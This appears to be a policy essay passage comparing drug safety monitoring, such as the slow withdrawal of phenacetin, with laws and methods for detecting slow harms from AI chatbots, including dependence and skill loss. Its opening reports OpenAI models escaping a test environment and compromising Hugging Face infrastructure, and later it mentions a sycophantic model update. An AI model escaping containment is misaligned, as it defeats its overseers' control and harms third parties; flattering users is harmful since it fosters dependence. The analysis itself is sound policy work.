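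Even sudden events may fall outside the reporting rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this event but that developers may not have to report future ones.

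### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, deals with catastrophes. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. It also includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a "single incident". Phenacetin would not have met that definition, because the deaths it caused happened separately over time.

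New York's RAISE Act has a similar purpose. In the version legislators passed in June 2025, developers had to report events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from a model's own criminal conduct. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's but kept the 72-hour reporting deadline. A loss of skill among recruiters is not a critical harm under either version.

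Neither law can be counted as monitoring for slow harm. Legislators wrote both for a different danger, so it would be unfair to call this a defect.

SB 243 covers everyday use of companion chatbots. As signed in October 2025, it requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports are similar to the periodic reports in drug law, and the state will publish the data. The data will be hard to interpret, because operators don't have to report how many users they have or how long those users have been using the chatbot. The reports also don't cover dependence or isolation unless they lead to a crisis.

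Congress has not passed a comparable law. One bill would make developers of advanced AI report incidents and submit to outside audits, but none of the bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor by mid-September. By December there were three major proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator to have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison mentions no duty to follow users after release. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, but this would not obviously help a user who has gradually lost a skill. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

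### AI sold as a medical device

Medical AI has stricter rules because its makers usually need clearance or certification before they can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that a device may have caused, or about a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. They would not have had to report the fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate, since the software hadn't malfunctioned and nobody could have named a patient whose adenoma a doctor missed because of the software.

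Manufacturers can plan to look further, but few seem to. Dolin and colleagues report that 9% of registered tools had a plan for surveillance after release, which matches a review of 692 AI devices by Muralidharan and colleagues (2024). That review found that about 62 devices had a prospective study after release mentioned in the summary the FDA publishes when it lets a device onto the market. Other manufacturers may have had plans that the summaries left out, so the true share could be higher, but a hospital deciding whether to buy one of these devices would have had only the summary to go on.

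European rules on medical devices are better suited to slow harms than the AI Act. Under the AI Act, makers of medical AI have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because other incidents fall under the Medical Device Regulation. According to the Commission's draft guidance, that regulation counts "any undesirable side-effect" as an incident, even if the device works properly. It also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in incidents that aren't serious on their own, if the increase could alter the balance of benefit and risk. This is close to the method Williams and Scurrell want for adding up many mild harms from AI in general. A lawyer could still argue that a doctor's loss of skill isn't a side effect because side effects happen to patients. Manufacturers also can't detect an increase unless somebody reports the individual cases.

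On 6 November 2025, an FDA advisory committee discussed chatbots that provide therapy. The FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device for mental health, so it asked the committee about a hypothetical one, a prescription chatbot for adults with depression. It asked what evidence was needed before release and how to monitor the chatbot afterwards. It was sensible to ask before millions of patients had been exposed. But the committee's advice doesn't bind the FDA, and device rules depend on what a product's maker says it is for. A company that sells its chatbot for companionship or "wellness" can usually avoid those rules, even if many customers use it as a therapist.

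### Do companies report only because they could lose approval?

The main argument against copying drug law for AI is that the incentives differ. A drug company can lose permission to sell its product if it hides reports of harm, but most AI products never needed permission. An AI developer that looks for slow harm and finds it gets bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits, while a competitor that doesn't look avoids both.

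American law already requires reports from companies whose products need no approval. Makers of dietary supplements, cosmetics and non-prescription drugs sold without individual approval have 15 business days to tell the FDA about serious adverse events reported to them. Rules like these would have covered the headache powders. Legislators can therefore impose a reporting duty without an approval system, as long as they attach a penalty to the duty.

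The power to withhold approval probably matters more for expensive studies. Before a drug goes on sale, its maker has a strong reason to agree to whatever study the regulator wants. Afterwards, the regulator has to threaten to remove a drug that patients depend on, which is hard to do over a missed deadline. After five or six years, companies still hadn't started a fifth of the studies, which suggests that the threat is not very convincing.

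If regulators had the power to approve AI models, they might be better able to enforce follow-up by developers than by drug companies. A company may bring out a drug once and sell it for decades, whereas a developer wants to release a new model every few months. The regulator could refuse to consider the next model until the developer had delivered the promised follow-up of people using the last one. The MONITOR Act, one of the three federal proposals, would require approval before an advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But the Act would not cover smaller companies that build companion apps on models that anyone can download.

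Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office can also fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it ignores a demand for information. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, that is about €1.4 million a day. By comparison, the FDA can fine a company at most $10 million in total for a continuing failure to carry out an ordered study. The AI Office can also order a company to keep data the office needs to check compliance, which could preserve records of use that the company would otherwise delete.

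The AI Office can fine companies only for breaking a duty, and no part of the AI Act clearly requires a long-term study of users. Its power to fine also expires five years after an infringement ends, which is too soon for a harm that emerges as slowly as phenacetin's. If a company broke the rules from 2028 to 2029, its users might not discover the harm until after 2034, when the AI Office could no longer fine the company.

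### Lawsuits, contracts and protected reports

Liability can give companies a reason to monitor even without a regulator. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits over rofecoxib, a sum large enough to get other companies' attention. But the settlement came three years after the drug was withdrawn and followed several randomised trials. Someone suing an AI company over loneliness would have much weaker evidence. If the relative risk was below 2, they would also face the same difficulty as under Article 73. Some American courts have rejected claims against drug companies for this reason.

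The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software and AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, and extends the usual ten-year limit on claims to 25 years when an injury was slow to appear. This extension is one of the few provisions in these laws that legislators clearly wrote for slow harms. The recruiters would still get nothing, because losing a skill isn't a personal injury.

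Liability can also discourage monitoring. If a company runs a three-year study and finds that its chatbot makes people lonelier, people who sue the company can use the study as evidence that it knew about the harm, while a company that ran no study can say that nobody knew. Courts could reduce this advantage by treating a failure to investigate a plausible harm as negligence in itself, but companies would then have to guess which harms a judge will later consider plausible.

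For harms at work, contracts may be more effective. A large employer could refuse to buy the recruiters' system unless its maker supplied records of how much each person used it. If the employer also tested its staff without the system once a year, it would have data on both exposure and outcome. In most other cases, AI companies hold the exposure data and health services hold the outcome data. Hospitals and school districts could do the same, and they have a direct interest in the results because they will need people who can work when the system fails. An employer that plans to replace its recruiters has much less reason to care. Contracts are also unlikely to help people who download companion apps at home, since nobody negotiates on their behalf.

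The third possibility is to protect people who report voluntarily, which Gailmard and colleagues favour for incidents outside their short mandatory list. American aviation has done this since the 1970s. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. This works because a pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude generally knows it. Protection makes people more willing to report what they already know, but it doesn't make a company run a three-year study to find out what it doesn't know.

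Legal protection for companies that disclose harms could help if it covered studies as well as incidents. For example, a regulator might promise not to fine a company over a harm that the company discovered through its own research and published within 60 days. The company should still be liable to compensate the users who were harmed, so that they don't bear the cost of encouraging disclosure.

The easiest part of drug law to copy would be the periodic report with its list of missing information. A law could require one every year for any AI product with more than, say, ten million users. The company would state how many people had used the product for more than one, two and three years, which slow harms it had looked for and how, and which it had not looked for. It would not need approval to sell the product, and nobody would have to prove harm. A company could fill the report with reassuring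 generalities, as drug companies sometimes do, so the regulator would need someone to read it and the power to order a study of whatever was missing. The reports should stay annual as the product gets older, whereas drug reports become less frequent.

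## Acting on a signal and checking that the action worked

By the early 1960s, doctors in Switzerland, Sweden and Australia had published evidence that painkillers containing phenacetin damaged the kidneys. Most countries left the drug on sale for another 15 to 25 years.

| Country | Action on phenacetin | Years from the 1953 Zurich paper to the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Scandinavia | Off the market by the late 1960s (Swedish law from the early 1960s) | About 15 |
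| Australia | Vincent's dropped it in 1967 and Bex in 1975; legal ban in 1977; limits on all compound painkillers in 1979 | 24 |
| Canada | Off the market in 1978 | 25 |
| Britain | Ban in 1980 | 27 |
| Switzerland | Ban in 1981; gone from shops by the end of 1983 | 28 |
| United States | Warning labels from 1964; ban in 1983 | 30 |
| West Germany | Ban in 1986 | 33 |
| Belgium | The two most misused brands dropped it in 1972 and 1981; ban in 1988 | 35 |

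Most of these dates come from the NHMRC. The Swedish and Swiss dates come from Mihatsch and colleagues, and the German date comes from *Analgesic anephropathy* in Altmeyers Encyclopedia, a German medical reference. According to the Federal Register (1998), the US government's official journal, the FDA withdrew its approvals on 4 November 1983 because of the "high potential for harm to the kidneys" and possible blood disorders when people abused the drug.

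### Why it took so long

Scientific doubt was one reason. Researchers disagreed about which ingredient was to blame, and according to Mihatsch and colleagues, not everyone accepted that painkillers caused the disease at all until 1984. Regulators waited a long time, but they imposed most of the bans before everyone agreed.

In Australia, NHMRC committees began discussing the problem regularly in 1962. Kidney specialists formed a society in the mid-1960s and used it to press the government for controls. In 1977, 15 years after the committees' regular discussions began, the NHMRC's council recommended making compound painkillers prescription-only. The two main manufacturers acted separately, under pressure from researchers and the public, and for eight years Vincent's was sold without phenacetin while Bex still contained it.

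The manufacturers had little commercial reason to discourage heavy use. Someone who took 35 powders a day bought about as many in a month as 500 people who took two a month each. Switzerland may have had a similar problem on a larger scale. Basle was a centre of the drug industry and produced phenacetin. The Swiss ban came only when more than a quarter of new dialysis and transplant patients had the disease. These facts suggest, but don't prove, that the industry delayed the ban.

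Habit also kept demand high. Overuse in the Newcastle region usually began around school-leaving age, and one of Fairley's patients took 100 doses a day.

Phenacetin's withdrawal was slow even compared with those of other drugs. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found a median of six years between the first published report of a reaction and the first withdrawal in any country. For a quarter of the drugs, it took 15 years or more. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

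The median delay was three years for drugs launched after 1960, but some of that improvement may not be real, because the review ended in 2014 and so missed any later withdrawals of the newer drugs. Among these drugs, the delay did not consistently get shorter, and those whose harms were discovered sooner were not withdrawn any faster afterwards. Onakpoya and colleagues also left out non-prescription medicines, such as the headache powders.

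For 71% of withdrawals, case reports were the best evidence available beforehand. Regulators can evidently act without a trial when doctors describe convincing cases. This precedent is less encouraging for harms such as loneliness, because a single case of loneliness in a chatbot user is not convincing evidence that the chatbot caused it.

Newer American evidence is similar. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that Doernberg and colleagues analyzed 560 drugs approved between 2001 and 2019 to see whether the FDA acted sooner after a 2007 law let it order safety studies. The estimated time to the first safety action was 60% shorter for drugs approved after the law, but the 95% interval ran from 85% shorter to 7% longer, so they couldn't rule out no change. The clearest improvement was in actions taken within five years of approval, where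 the median time fell from 3.1 years to 1.8, but that doesn't help much with a harm that takes ten years to appear.

The FDA also took about a third as long to act on drugs for which it had ordered a study at approval. The studies may have helped it act sooner, or the FDA may have ordered them for the drugs it was already worried about.

### Taking out one ingredient

Manufacturers replaced the phenacetin in their powders with paracetamol or salicylamide, a relative of aspirin. The Newcastle team found the new mixtures no less toxic. Nanra and colleagues thought aspirin caused most of the damage and phenacetin played a secondary part. If they were right, Vincent's customers gained almost nothing from the removal of phenacetin in 1967.

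New South Wales restricted all compound painkillers two years after the phenacetin ban, whereas Flanders, in northern Belgium, restricted phenacetin but left the other mixtures on open sale. This difference allowed a rough test of whether the other mixtures also destroyed kidneys. If they did, the disease should have declined more slowly in Flanders. Michielsen and De Schepper (2001), in *Trends of analgesic nephropathy in two high-endemic regions with different legislation*, found similar trends in both places, including among people aged 45 to 54. The comparison is imperfect because phenacetin left the Belgian market in stages over 16 years.

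Noels, Elseviers and de Broe (1995), in *Impact of legislative measures on the sales of analgesics*, compared Belgium, France and Sweden and reached the opposite conclusion. They credited Sweden's low rate of the disease to laws that kept addictive mixtures off the market, and wanted the same laws everywhere. But Sweden had also removed phenacetin early, so we can't tell from its low rate which restriction worked. France's official rate had always been low too, and the researchers concluded that sales can differ greatly under permissive laws, depending on how companies market painkillers and what people buy.

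The autopsies in Basle favour the narrower explanation. About 3% of people examined there in 1980 had the disease. Twenty years later, Mihatsch and colleagues examined 616 people and found one case, a woman who had received a kidney transplant 14 years before she died. Paracetamol mixtures had been on sale throughout. Mihatsch had thought the 1981 ban inadequate because he suspected that paracetamol combined with aspirin-like drugs could cause the disease.

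Removing phenacetin therefore probably accounted for most of the benefit, but nobody could have been sure of that in 1979. The broader Australian restriction would have protected people whichever ingredient caused the harm, but it also deprived people with occasional headaches of a product that probably did them no harm.

An AI developer that suspects that its chatbot makes people dependent faces the same choice. It could make the replies less flattering and leave everything else unchanged, including the memory, the affectionate tone and the messages inviting users back. This would work only if flattery was the cause. Otherwise, the harm would continue after the company had announced a solution, and users would see less reason to be careful.

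John Stewart, a Sydney kidney specialist, thought the most effective measure would instead be to remove the caffeine, because it made the powders addictive. The remaining ingredients would have been just as toxic per gram, but people might have taken far less. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to remove any feature that brings people back when they had meant to stop, even if the feature itself does no harm.

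### Fewer powders at once, fewer dialysis patients much later

In November 1979, five months after New South Wales restricted compound painkillers by law, researchers in Newcastle checked the effect by repeating a household survey they had done in November 1977. The share of homes with these painkillers had fallen markedly. The researchers also looked for unintended effects of the law and found no substantial increase in people asking doctors for prescriptions or reporting health problems.

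Other changes in those two years, including the national ban on phenacetin, may have affected the survey's results. The survey also measured the packets people kept at home rather than kidney damage. But it did show within months that the law had affected what people kept at home.

The full effect of the restriction on kidney disease took decades to appear. The number of Australians starting dialysis or receiving a transplant because of painkiller-related kidney disease peaked in 1980–1984, at almost eight times the level of 1965–1969. A health minister checking in 1984 whether the law had worked would therefore have seen the worst figures on record. The timeline in NHMRC's *Preventing analgesic overuse* dates the start of the decline to 1987, eight years after the restriction.

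ANZDATA (1999), the dialysis and transplant registry for Australia and New Zealand, reported that the disease accounted for 5% of new Australian patients in 1997, the lowest share in 20 years. The annual number returned to about its late-1960s level only in 2020–2024.

Dialysis was new and scarce in the 1960s, and many people with the disease must have died without entering any registry. Part of the rise to the peak in these patient counts therefore reflects more dialysis machines. But Australia's population has more than doubled since then, so the same number of patients now means less than half the rate.

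The long tail is consistent with the course of the disease. In the Newcastle region, people who began overusing powders when they left school could have kidney disease by 30 and kidney failure at any age from 30 to 60. Someone who started at 15 in 1975 would have turned 60 in 2020. According to Altmeyers Encyclopedia, giving up the powders usually halted the disease if the kidneys were not yet badly damaged, so the law came too late for people who already had severe kidney damage.

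Chang, Mathew and McDonald (2008), in *Analgesic nephropathy and renal replacement therapy in Australia*, found the same pattern when they divided the patients by age. The decline came earlier and faster among people under 55. Among those aged 75 to 84, the number living on dialysis or with a transplant because of painkillers was still rising a quarter of a century after the restriction. This is fairly good evidence that the law worked, because younger people had less time to take powders before 1979. If doctors had just stopped using the diagnosis, the numbers should have fallen at every age at about the same time.

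The effects of acting on a slow harm from AI should appear in a similar order. Checks can start with exposure, such as whether people spend fewer hours with a companion chatbot or whether doctors do more examinations without software. Harm should fall next among people who started using the system after the change, and last among long-term users, some of whom may never recover what they lost. If a company makes its chatbot less flattering and its heaviest users are just as lonely six months later, it has learned very little about whether the change will work.

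### Changing a model and recalling one

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user within days, as OpenAI did when it reversed the sycophantic update of April 2025. Drug recalls don't work as well, because people keep old tablets at home.

But this shortens only the last step. Phenacetin was on sale for 66 years before anyone published a suspicion that it was harmful, and Australia took another 24 years to ban it. Even if Australia could have removed the drug from every home overnight in 1977, it would still have had record numbers of dialysis patients in the early 1980s.

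With downloadable models, however, the developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can then copy them, alter them and run them offline. The developer can take down the original file, but it can't delete or repair the copies and usually doesn't know who has them. If it discovers after three years that the model makes people dependent, it can publish a better version, but it can't make people switch.

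Phenacetin never entirely disappeared. *Phenacetin a toxic adulterant found in illicit street drugs* (2021), an alert from the American forensic science centre CFSRE, says that dealers now commonly mix it into illegal drugs. In a nine-year Dutch study, the share of cocaine samples containing phenacetin rose from 1.6% to 40.6%, peaking at 48% in 2006.

Even so, the kidney disease nearly vanished, because people with headaches bought the painkillers that shops stocked. An incomplete recall can therefore do a lot of good. Most people who talk to a companion app don't know which model it uses and would not install one themselves. A regulator could reach them through the companies that run the apps, even if the model's weights stayed in circulation. The regulator would be least likely to reach the people most attached to a particular model, because they have the strongest reason to find a copy.

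### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-4o, so its users could not keep a copy. On 7 August 2025 the company released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described losing a friend or a partner. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. In late January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did.

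OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and didn't present the retirement as a safety measure. If 300 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% would be 300,000 people, probably including many of those most attached to the model. By then, families had sued OpenAI over the suicides of people who had confided in GPT-4o. So there were reasons to think that the model was dangerous for some users, and that losing it would hurt others, or even the same ones.

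There is little systematic evidence of how people coped. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, studied 2,428 posts from 2023 to 2025 on two Reddit forums about AI risks and chatbot addiction. One post described a long emotional dependence on an AI system, followed by distress after the platform changed. Emotion-rating software scored the post higher for disgust and fear than for sadness. A single post can't show how common such distress is, and people who join a forum on chatbot addiction aren't typical users.

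Protests on social media have the same weakness. They also do not show whether the distress lasted or, like caffeine withdrawal headaches, passed.

The Newcastle researchers asked households about their health before and after the law. OpenAI could similarly have surveyed a random sample of regular GPT-4o users before it announced the retirement, and again after a week, a month and six months. It could also have retired the model at randomly assigned times for different users, so that those still waiting formed a comparison group, although the announcement itself would have upset some of them.

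Restoring the model in August spared people a sudden loss, but it also gave those who were already dependent another six months with GPT-4o. A gradual withdrawal is a possible compromise. When Character.AI decided in late 2025 to stop open-ended chats for users under 18, it first limited them to two hours a day and then reduced the limit before the cutoff on 25 November. A taper gives people time to make other arrangements and lets the company pause if many of them are in trouble.

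### Warnings, limits, new defaults and removal

Drug regulators seldom begin by removing a drug from the market. In the analysis that AJMC reported, 14.5% of the drugs received a new or stronger boxed warning, the most prominent warning on an American label, and only 1.4% came off the market for safety reasons.

Warnings are easy to issue and leave people free to decide, but they only work if people can act on them. Phenacetin carried a kidney warning in the United States for 19 years, and the FDA still concluded in 1983 that the danger was too great. A label was unlikely to do much for someone taking 30 powders a day. Many people who use chatbots compulsively already know they have a problem. Zhu and colleagues classified 153 of the Reddit posts as about relapse, recovery and support. ChatGPT now shows a message suggesting a break in long sessions, which may help someone who has lost track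 of time but probably does less for someone who has already tried and failed to quit.

Limits on supply have better evidence behind them. Britain restricted the size of painkiller packs in 1998. Hawton and Simkin, in *UK Legislation on Analgesic Packs*, found that suicides with paracetamol and aspirin-like drugs fell by 22% in the following year and stayed lower for the next two years. Australia made low-strength codeine prescription-only in February 2018. The University of Sydney (2019) described the resulting fall in codeine poisonings as "massive and abrupt". Hospital + Healthcare's *Codeine misuse reduced by prescription-only changes* reports that calls to a poisons centre about low-strength codeine fell by 79% in the first 12 months. Calls about high-strength codeine, which the restriction didn't affect, did not change significantly, so the fall was probably not part of a general trend.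 Calls about other opioids didn't rise significantly either, so people don't seem to have switched to something equally dangerous.

Both measures dealt with overdoses, which are sudden. A small pack can save someone who swallows whatever is in the house during a crisis, but a person who takes 12 powders a day for ten years will buy more packs. A daily time limit on a chatbot is better suited to slow harm because it directly restricts cumulative use, although a user can get around it by opening a second app.

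Changing the default requires nothing from the user. Vincent's no longer contained phenacetin after 1967, so people who bought it stopped taking the drug whether or not they knew it could harm their kidneys. For AI, Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison of neutral and flattering chatbots offers some support for changing defaults. OpenAI's figures on its GPT-5 update are weaker evidence because they cover the model's responses, not how users fared.

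Removal has the strongest record against slow harm, but it also does the most damage if the suspicion is wrong. While the evidence is uncertain, it makes sense to start with a milder step, provided that step has a deadline, which the American warning on phenacetin lacked. For example, a regulator that required warnings on companion chatbots could announce at the outset that it would impose daily limits if compulsive use had not fallen by a set amount within two years.
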